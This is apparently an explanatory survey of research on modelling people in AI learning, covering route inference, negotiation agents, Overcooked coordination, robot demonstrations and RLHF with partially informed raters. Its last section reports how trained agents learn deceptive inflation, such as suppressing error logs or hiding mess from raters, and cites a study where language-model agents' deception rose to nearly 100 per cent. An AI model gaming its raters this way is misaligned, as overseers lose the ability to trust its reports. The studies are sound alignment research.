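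The method has a planning horizon, H. For the first H steps, the modelled traveller makes noisy choices among all the ways onward, as in Boltzmann choice. After that, she follows the single best route to her destination, so rewards at the far end of the trip still count, whereas a cut-off would exclude them. With H = 0 she never deviates from the best route, and with unlimited H her choices are noisy all the way, as in maximum entropy IRL.

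A horizon of ten steps worked best. An average drive in the data covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments, so ten steps is roughly the next kilometre. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many alternatives nearby and rely on approximations further away. The evidence for this is slight, because the ten-step model predicted 50.3 per cent of drives exactly in nine test cities and the model with an unlimited horizon predicted 50.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The practical case for ten steps is stronger, because training was 70 per cent faster.

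### What "better routes" means

The 16 to 24 per cent improvement is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The researchers split two weeks of trips by date, trained the model on the earlier or later part and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a hand-tuned system that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

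| Trips | Exact matches, hand-tuned system | Exact matches, learned reward | Overlap, hand-tuned system | Overlap, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The headline percentages are relative, so the 16 per cent improvement for driving means about 7 more exact matches in every 100 trips. The 24 per cent figure covers mopeds and scooters only in the test cities, because worldwide data for them weren't available. An exact match is a strict standard, since one different turn counts as a failure. Overlap, the share of all road segments in either route that appear in both, rose much less.

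Both measures compare a recommendation with what people did. They don't account for whether the traveller arrived sooner, enjoyed the drive or would choose the same road again.

### What a trip log can't show

The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were probably following the app's directions. A driver may have taken a road because she liked it, because she trusted the app or because she didn't know another way, and the log would be the same in each case. If she was following directions, the app planned the route, so it isn't evidence of how far ahead she plans. A model trained on such trips may also partly relearn the app's earlier recommendations.

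Some of the learned rewards correct errors in the map rather than reflect people's preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the hand-tuned system sent people on a long detour down a narrow road. Drivers kept using the gated road, so the model gave that segment a large positive adjustment, which cancelled the error. If someone corrected the map but left the adjustment in place, the model would favour the road too strongly.

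Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, even after they removed trips with loops or poor location data. They also found that a model trained in one region predicted routes less well in others, which they attribute to local preferences. Local map errors could also cause this, because most of the parameters are specific to individual roads.

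More trips of the same kind wouldn't show why people took these routes. Varying what the app offers could provide better evidence. For instance, the app could show the coast road first to a random half of the drivers at a junction. If many more of them took it than the other drivers did, the earlier motorway trips were poor evidence that drivers preferred the motorway.

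## Agents that act on their model of a partner

When a navigation app recommends a road, it influences the trips it will later learn from. Any agent that works alongside a person has the same problem. The person may change what she does because of the agent, form her own expectations of it, or act differently because she knows it is learning from her. Researchers have studied these effects with agents that negotiate with people, cook with them in a video game, and learn from them how to carry a cup of coffee.

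### What a negotiator thinks the other side wants

*Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) studies bargaining in a board game. Players try to reach a goal square, and they must hand in a chip of the matching colour to enter a coloured square. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. A player who falls short loses 25 points for each square still to go, and every unused chip is worth 10 points. One player, the proposer, offers to swap chips with another, the responder. The responder can accept this offer, accept one from a third player, or turn both down. The proposer can see the responder's chips but not the third player's.

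In one example, the proposer is one square from the goal but lacks the blue chip she needs. The responder has a blue chip but is stuck two squares away. If the proposer trades for the blue chip by giving the responder a chip that moves him one square closer, she gains 115 points and he gains 15. The responder may still refuse, out of resentment at the uneven split or because the third player has offered more.

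The model of the proposer therefore contains a smaller model of the responder, which represents what the proposer believes and may be wrong:

U = w₁ × (proposer's gain) + w₂ × (responder's gain)

V = v₁ × (responder's gain) + v₂ × (proposer's gain)

P(accept) = exp(V) / (exp(V) + exp(z) + 1)

expected value = U × P(accept)

U is what the offer is worth to the proposer, and V is what she thinks it is worth to the responder. She thinks the third player's offer is worth z to the responder, and the 1 stands for rejecting every offer. She then picks among the roughly 40 to 400 possible offers by Boltzmann choice.

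Separating U and V helps explain generosity. In earlier negotiation experiments by Gal and colleagues, people often offered more than the other side needed to accept. They may have liked giving, or expected the other side to reject a smaller offer. The invented example below compares a selfish proposer who expects a tough responder with a generous one who expects any offer to be accepted and counts each point the responder gains as half a point of her own.

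| Offer | Expected value to the selfish proposer | Expected value to the generous proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 50, give 10 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 + 5 = 55 |
| Keep 40, give 40 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Keep 50, give 110 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 + 55 = 105 |
| Keep 40, give 140 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 + 70 = 110 |

If only the first two offers are possible, both proposers give 40. If only the last two are possible, the responder is sure to accept either, so the selfish proposer keeps 50 and the generous one still gives more. Ficici and Pfeffer use the same idea to prove that their model is identifiable. When offers are so good that the responder is certain to accept, only the proposer's preferences affect her choice, so her choices among them reveal w. Her choices among less attractive offers then reveal v and z. The proof covers one type of proposer at a time, and different mixtures of types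 might produce the same behaviour. The proof is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Ficici and Pfeffer assume from the start how a proposer turns preferences and beliefs into an offer.

### Slightly wrong beliefs

The data came from 69 people who played 15 rounds each, giving 536 decisions by proposers. Ficici and Pfeffer fitted several versions of the model and tested them on held-out decisions. The table shows their results converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each version gave to the proposer's actual offer.

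| Assumption about proposers | Probability of the actual offer |
|---|---|
| They choose at random | 0.67% |
| They think the responder has the same preferences as they do | 1.11% |
| They don't think about the responder | 1.20% |
| They have correct beliefs about responders | 1.68% |
| They all have the same beliefs, which may be wrong | 1.69% |
| Their beliefs may be wrong and may differ | 1.71% |

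Allowing for wrong beliefs improves the fit only slightly, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the finding that people had "slightly incorrect beliefs" is tentative. The evidence that proposers think about the responder is much stronger. A model in which proposers think everyone is like themselves fitted worse than one that left out the responder, so modelling someone's beliefs badly can be worse than not modelling them at all.

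The fitted model suggests that proposers misjudged how common two kinds of responder were. About two thirds of responders cared a lot about their own gain, and the rest cared little about it and disliked seeing the proposer gain. About 74 per cent of proposers behaved as if the two kinds were equally common, and the other 26 per cent as if nearly everyone were of the first kind. On average, proposers believed that 62 per cent of responders were of the first kind, close to the true 67 per cent. An agent that assumed proposers' beliefs were correct could predict them fairly well as a group, but it would misjudge many of them individually.

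### Imitating people or exploiting them

In a companion study, *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) tested agents built on models of this kind. They used a version of the game with two competing proposers. An agent played one proposer, and people drawn from 59 new participants played the other proposer and the responder. Some agents imitated people by making the offer that the model rated as most likely for a human proposer. Others used the models of the responder and the rival proposer to work out which offer would earn them the most.

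| Who made the offers | Offers accepted in 45 games | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Imitator: proposers ignore the other players | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Imitator: proposers think about the responder | 19.8 | 1,325 | 1,418 |
| Imitator: proposers think about both players | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best of the agents that maximised their own gain | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

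Imitators did better the more their model included, and the fullest one did about as well as people. The agents that tried to maximise their own gain earned less than that imitator and left the responder less than a third as much as the imitator did, even though the best of them used the same models of the other players as the best imitator. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that the responder model's predictions were too optimistic about aggressive offers. The imitator never made such offers, so the error didn't hurt it, but the maximising agents sought out the offers where the model was wrong. This is a general risk for an agent that optimises against a model of a person. The games started from positions where the agents behaved differently, which exaggerates the gaps between them.

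Proposers can also reason about what the rival thinks they will do. A model with this extra level fit about as well as the simpler version, and the computation grows exponentially with each level. In *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, Qu, Doshi and Goodie report that earlier research found people generally don't go beyond one level, but that newer evidence suggests they go deeper in games that are purely competitive and therefore simpler to think about.

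### Cooking with a stranger

An agent that wrongly expects people to play perfectly can often still do well in a purely competitive game, but it can do badly in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with a small example. In the competitive version, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent slips. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that should earn them 8 points, but they get only 1 if its partner slips.

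To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which has since become a standard test of cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. A game lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither cook can make a soup alone.

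Some agents learned by self-play, training with copies of themselves, and others trained with a model of a person. To build this model, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from the state of the game. An agent then learned by reinforcement to earn as many points as possible with this simulated person. A second simulated person, trained on separate recordings, served as the test partner.

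The self-play agents scored extremely well when paired with themselves but far worse with the test partner, where they struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people. The agents trained with the human model did much better with the test partner. When paired with real people, they also outscored the self-play agents in most kitchens, though by less, and only some of the differences were statistically significant. They did so even though the human model was considerably worse at predicting real people than simulated ones. Judging from the games, the benefit came from agents adapting to their partner's actions.

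A model of the person can also make things worse. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning algorithm, which works out the best sequence of moves in advance, either the exact model of its test partner or the slightly different one learned from other recordings. It did well with the exact model but could do much worse with the learned one, because the two players got stuck. As in the negotiation game, the agent that optimised hardest was the most sensitive to errors in its model.

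### Whether agents still need recordings of people

Another weakness of the recordings is that models cloned from them cover only part of the range of real play, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found by comparing how players and their cloned models divide up the work. An agent trained or tested with these models never encounters some kinds of partner.

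An alternative is to train with a varied set of artificial partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced a widely used method for this, fictitious co-play. Several agents learn by self-play from different starting points, and copies of each are saved early, midway and late in training. A new agent then learns to cook with all of these copies, including the less skilled early ones. By the time it works with a person, it has trained with partners of varied habits and skill levels, but in only one kitchen.

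Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead. Two copies of an agent that always train in the same kitchen can settle on an arbitrary habit that a stranger won't share, such as one of them always going round clockwise. Such habits are less useful if every game takes place in a different kitchen. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Agents trained across these kitchens by self-play, with no recordings of people, scored higher with real people than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen. Participants also rated them better to work with than any of the alternatives.

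The newest version varies both partners and kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained six partners across many kitchens, saved each at three stages, and then trained a new agent, CECP, with all the saved versions. CECP also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating both its partner's move and its own effect on the kitchen. Seventy-three people each played a game with CECP and with five other agents, in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than all five in both test kitchens, although it had not trained in them and most of the other agents had. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

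CECP seems to have formed a model of its partner without being given one. A simple classifier could identify from CECP's internal activity whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. With weak partners, CECP put its last onion where it would complete at least one soup, but with strong partners it used the nearest pot and relied on the partner to fill the other. The classifier's skill estimates for human partners loosely tracked their self-reported experience. Zhang and colleagues caution that CECP's model captures general skill, not what a particular partner is about to do.

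Explicitly predicting the partner's moves still helps. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent with real people in all five kitchens. The version that predicted its partner's behaviour and chose its own actions accordingly had the highest average score in each kitchen, and the version without predictions did worst overall. When a soup is ready, for example, an agent that expects the person to deliver it can start on the next one.

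In *Overcooked*, an agent no longer needs recordings of people to cooperate well with them, but it still benefits from some model of its partner. This result may not hold in other settings. Both players can see the whole kitchen and want the same thing, so the agent never has to work out what the person wants or has failed to notice. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate even as a test of coordination with new partners, and adds features such as chance events.

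### People adapt to the agent

A model learned from games between people describes how people behave with other people. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people playing *Overcooked* with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI. This didn't change the team's score. But an agent that inferred preferences from the deliveries might conclude that people like delivering, when they may only have been doing the work it left undone.

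Pairs of people in the same experiments improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy, while the scores of people paired with the AI stayed flat. *NestRL* (2026) trains agents for partners who adapt to them, using a version of *Overcooked* in which players must settle on one of several recipes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains agents with a variety of imperfect partners, and these agents bumped into real people less often per dish delivered.

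How a person adapts to an agent depends on what she expects it to do, so her expectations are another thing for the agent to infer. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), people moved a figure past a virtual agent on a grid, and their moves revealed some of what they expected the agent to do. Someone who keeps her distance from a robot may dislike robots, or she may think this one hasn't seen her. In the second case, the robot could help by showing that it has seen her.

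### Asking about what a person neglected

A robot that learns from demonstrations can misread a person who attends to only part of a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too focused on the cup to think about it.

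A single rationality parameter can't represent this, because she is careful about one thing and careless about another. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature of the task its own β:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the movement's score on feature i (such as distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much she cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how closely she attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ.

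The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Some features vary more than others regardless of attention, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much it varies in each case. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the demonstrator neglected the feature. Suppose the observed spread in distances from the laptop has a probability of 0.1 if she attended to that distance and 0.6 if she neglected it. If attention and neglect were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected it is 0.86. The full method uses a language model to remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork, and then compares every possible set of neglected features among the rest.

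The robot then says what it is unsure about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from them, it gives the laptop a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for everything else.

As a simplified example of the weighting, suppose a person gives ten demonstrations while thinking about the cup, and then five while thinking about the laptop. Each demonstration either keeps away from the laptop or doesn't, and either keeps the cup upright or doesn't. If β is always 1, the best estimate of how much she cares about a feature is the logarithm of the odds that she gets it right. The weighted estimate instead sets β to 0 for whichever feature she was neglecting at the time.

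| Feature | First ten | Next five | Estimate treating all alike | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Cup upright | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

Treating all the demonstrations alike makes her seem to care less about both, because each set adds noise about the one she wasn't thinking about. If she kept away from the laptop only half the time even when thinking about it, the weighted estimate would be zero, and the robot could conclude that she really doesn't mind.

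In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified as neglected generally worked better than asking about random ones, and nearly as well as knowing the neglected features in advance. The gain was small when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because movements that were good in other respects tended to keep the cup at a good height too.

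### How much the question helped

Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants got no guidance, watched the robot perform the task as learned so far, or heard which feature it was unsure about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 equals the full range between the worst and best movements in the test set.

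| Before the new demonstrations | How the robot learned from them | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | All alike | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot | All alike | −0.016 |
| Heard the question | All alike | −0.017 |
| Heard the question | Weighted by attention | +0.021 |

The gain over treating all demonstrations alike was 0.038, or about 4 per cent of the range. Without the weighting, the answers to the robot's question made the learned reward slightly worse. People who heard the question varied more on the features it didn't mention, presumably because they relaxed about them. An unweighted method treats this variation as evidence that they care less about those features.

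The weighting accounts for most of the measured gain. When the researchers applied it to all three groups of demonstrations, the groups no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. But without a question, the robot has no good reason to assume that people were thinking about the laptop. Participants who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had got wrong. Participants didn't find the question less tiring, however, and five preferred watching the robot while five preferred hearing the question.

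The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in a home. The question always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find it from people's own demonstrations. Participants knew that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The robot can only ask about features on its list. Mirsky and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can recognise that it has no way to represent what a person is trying to teach it.

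### When people act in order to teach

The researchers asked participants to give demonstrations that focused on what the robot didn't understand. Such demonstrations are a form of teaching, and someone who is teaching may behave differently from someone simply doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call the person who teaches pedagogic and the person who simply does the task literal.

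In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out considering the grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. The probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. So if the grass is allowed and a literal person happens to take the pavement, a robot that assumes she is pedagogic wrongly concludes that the grass is forbidden.

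Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. In any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst (neighbouring pairs may tie):

| Person | What the robot assumes | Why it does at least as well as the next pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | The robot's assumption is right |
| Pedagogic | Literal | She chose her behaviour to help a robot that takes her literally |
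| Literal | Literal | The robot's assumption is right |
| Literal | Pedagogic | – |

A robot that takes a teacher literally misses some of her hints but still benefits from her effort to teach. If it instead looks for hints when a person is behaving ordinarily, it infers some that the person didn't intend.

They then tested robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. The participants crossed a grid to reach a goal, and each of three colours of tile was either safe or lost them points. In half the conditions, they were rewarded only for their own score. In the teaching condition, they also earned whatever another person scored after watching them. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching from literal people did significantly worse than one that took teachers literally. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot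 did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, though that difference could be due to chance.

This is partly because not everyone teaches the way the model assumes. Only 70 per cent of people in the teaching condition fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When 30 per cent of simulated teachers behaved literally, the accuracy of the robot using the pedagogic model fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in these simulations, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

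Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers much better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer its causes worse. In their example, three people want one thing and six want another, but the robot assumes that the two are equally common. One model predicts everyone's behaviour exactly and another gets it partly wrong, yet the second infers what people want more accurately because its error happens to offset the robot's wrong prior. With the right prior, the first model would infer better. The example is contrived, but it means that a designer should test a model's inferences as well as its predictions.

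### Options the person never considered

Even a robot that knows why a person acts can be wrong about what else she could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

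The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which adds up all the options the person is assumed to have considered. For example, one kind of shopper might value the cheap packet 2 units more than the flashy one, while another kind has the opposite preference. With β = 1, buying the flashy packet raises the probability that a shopper is the second kind from 0.5 to 0.88. If the robot knows that she saw only the flashy packet, her purchase is no evidence of her preference, and the probability stays at 0.5.

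Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set. The table shows the average regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the real set. A negative number means the robot did better with the wrong set.

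| Did the person have the best route available? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

When the person has the best route available, the mistakes make little difference on average. They do the most harm when she doesn't have it and the robot's set also leaves out her other options. She may pick the less bad of two routes through lava, while the robot compares her route only with shorter ones that contain less lava. Her choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that she prefers longer routes and more lava. Such cases were rare, and the median regret was zero for every kind of mistake. One case out of 24 accounts for about half of the 2.059.

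Even a small, natural misunderstanding can produce regret. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that a task finishes there. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It wrongly inferred that she had rejected that route, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst case less likely. In their simulations, including too many options did much less harm than leaving some out, but including too many is also the mistake the robot made with the peanuts. They generated most of the sets at random, whereas real people overlook options for reasons that an agent could learn to expect, such as dull packaging or a low shelf. An agent can detect that its set is wrong, and fall back on something safe, when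 someone picks an option it thought impossible. It gets no such warning if she picks one it expected, so it may have to ask whether she saw the other packet.

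## Learning from raters who see only part of what happened

The shopper with the peanuts overlooked an option. Someone who judges an AI system's work can overlook part of the work itself. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use for language models and many other systems. A rater compares two answers, or two records of the system doing a task, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output a rater would prefer, and then train the system to score highly on it. The usual formula is Boltzmann choice between two options:

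P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

G is the return, the total reward over everything that happened. If raters follow this formula, unlimited comparisons determine every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect what the system should do. But the formula assumes that the rater knows what happened in A and B. A person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran.

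### A mess in the cupboard

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who receives only an observation, such as a log file. She forms a belief about the events behind it and judges it by their expected value:

score of observation o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. She then compares observations by Boltzmann choice, using these scores in place of the true returns.

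Suppose a robot tidies rooms and a rater judges photographs of the results. A room with a mess hidden in the cupboard looks the same as a tidy one. The rater would give a tidy room 10 and a room with a hidden mess 2. She thinks a room that looks tidy is 75 per cent likely to be tidy, so she scores it 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

| Room | True value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 10 | 8 |
| Mess hidden in the cupboard | 2 | 8 |
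| Visibly half-tidy | 5 | 5 |

Standard training treats the rater's score of 8 as the value of whatever the robot did. If the robot doesn't have time to finish, it should leave the room half-tidy, but training teaches it to push the rest into the cupboard. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. She scores a half-tidy room above a tidy-looking one only if she thinks the tidy-looking room is less than 37.5 per cent likely to be tidy, and then she also scores a really tidy room below a half-tidy one.

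The rater's belief may have been accurate at first, if three quarters of the tidy-looking rooms she rated really were tidy. But training changes the robot's behaviour, and once the robot hides the mess every time, the same belief is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew the robot's exact policy would give correct ratings on average without looking at anything, though they call this case unrealistic.

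### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against the best policy. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the rater overestimate its results more than she would under the best policy, and this earns it better ratings. In overjustification, the agent makes the rater underestimate its results less than she would under the best policy, but the results themselves are worse. An example of overjustification is a robot that leaves a cupboard open to show that there is no mess inside, although the open doors lower the room's value from 10 to 9. The rater gives this room 9. She gives a tidy room with closed doors only 8 because she can't see inside the cupboard, so training favours the worse room.

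They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the ratings but not in truth must show at least one of these failures, compared with a policy that is best in truth but not by the ratings. This follows from the definitions:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If one policy looks better than another but is worse, it has higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the other. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

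The paper's examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent has installed one package, worth 1, and can try to install a second. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt looks as if the agent stopped after the first package. A hidden failure brings the total to −5, because the rater would rather know about the failure.

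If the second installation succeeds half the time, trying it openly is worth 3.5 on average and trying it with errors suppressed is worth 3. But if a rater thinks a log without a message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, she will score trying it with errors suppressed at 4.5. With these values, training favours hiding errors unless she thinks such a log is at least 83 per cent likely to mean a hidden failure.

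In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent prints a long log, which the rater would rather not read. The agent learns to skip the installation if she is too ready to assume success, and to print the log if she is too doubtful.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports the same problem in language-model agents on three tasks, including online shopping and role-playing. The agents were sometimes deceptive before further training, and training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100 per cent on every task, because an agent could gain from actions that raters didn't see. A training method that models the rater's limited view brought the rate close to zero. In the role-playing task, the agent trained this way always admitted its errors and got low scores from the reward model, so a developer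 who looked only at those scores would have preferred the deceptive agent.

### What the rater's belief adds

If the developers know that the rater's belief is 75 per cent, they can interpret her 8 as an average. Let x be the value of a tidy room and y the value of a hidden mess:

0.75x + 0.25y = 8

The true values, 10 and 2, satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 8, or 6 and 14. In the last case, a hidden mess would be the best result. Adding 1 to x and subtracting 3 from y never changes the rater's score, so no number of ratings of the same photographs can determine x and y.

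A different observation of the same rooms can help. Suppose some photographs are blurred, and the rater thinks a room in a blurred photograph is 25 per cent likely to be tidy. She scores it 4, which gives a second equation, 0.25x + 0.75y = 4. Only x = 10 and y = 2 satisfy both equations.

Lang and colleagues give the general condition. Let B be the table of the rater's beliefs, with one row per observation, so that multiplying it by the list of returns gives her scores. Let Γ be the table that converts rewards for single states into returns for whole courses of events. Her comparisons determine the returns, up to a constant, exactly when

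ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all her scores the same, such as adding 1 to x and subtracting 3 from y. The second, im Γ, contains all the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The condition holds when the two sets share only zero, meaning no change. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and it can change which policy is best, unlike the harmless rescaling of rewards discussed earlier.

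They tested the idea in the two software tasks with a simulated rater whose beliefs the training method knew exactly.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a log with no message | Best policy | Standard training | Training that used her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| First task, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after one package | Installs openly | Stops after one package |
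| Second task, 50% | 90% success | Install quietly | Skips the installation | Installs quietly |
| Second task, 50% | 10% success | Install quietly | Prints a long log | Installs quietly |

Using her belief produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard training never did. In the first task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two. A reward function can therefore fit the ratings perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with errors suppressed, which gives the agent a reason to suppress them. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. The second task has no ambiguity.

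### Beliefs about features

As Lang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every possible course of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that a rater thinks about features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. An outcome's true value is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. Her rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths she believes are present.

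In an early experiment, raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball without holding it. If the developers had known that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they could have treated her approval as approval of grasping.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the aim is to write stories for a child called Alice. She rates four stories, and the developers know how strongly she perceives each of four features.

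| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two then show that rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story if she cares only about these four features and their effects add together.

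The developers can recover the rater's values whenever the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature lists that she believed she saw. If they know nothing in advance about what she likes, this condition is also necessary. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. For example, if the developers knew that a child's liking for scariness is always the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons, they wouldn't need Alice's rating of story 3.

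The rater can be wrong about some of what she sees and still meet the condition. In another example, she rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. She never believes she is looking at one, so her ratings don't show how much she minds security holes, and a reward function that favours them fits her feedback. If she then rates a fifth piece of code and notices a hole in it, the ambiguity disappears, although she is still wrong about the earlier one. Developers should therefore include examples in which each kind of fault is easy to spot.

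Developers won't know a rater's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that they can use a substitute model if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the rater's own model allows, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity under the substitute. They suggest building the substitute from two versions of a large neural network. One version reads the complete record of what the AI did. The other interprets the rater's observation as she would, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical evaluator or is an earlier, less capable version of the network. The developers fit reward weights on the second version's internal features to reproduce her ratings, then apply the same weights to the first version's features.

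In the simplest case, where the rater only lacks some information, both versions can be the same network. The only change from ordinary RLHF is that, during fitting, the reward model's input is what the rater saw instead of the full record. Lang and Forré report no experiments. They call imitating the rater's understanding the most speculative part of the proposal, because a network that answers like a typical evaluator may still represent the truth internally.

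### What the rater expects to happen next

A rater can also watch an entire clip and still be wrong about what would follow it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives worse than she expected, it may go over the edge.

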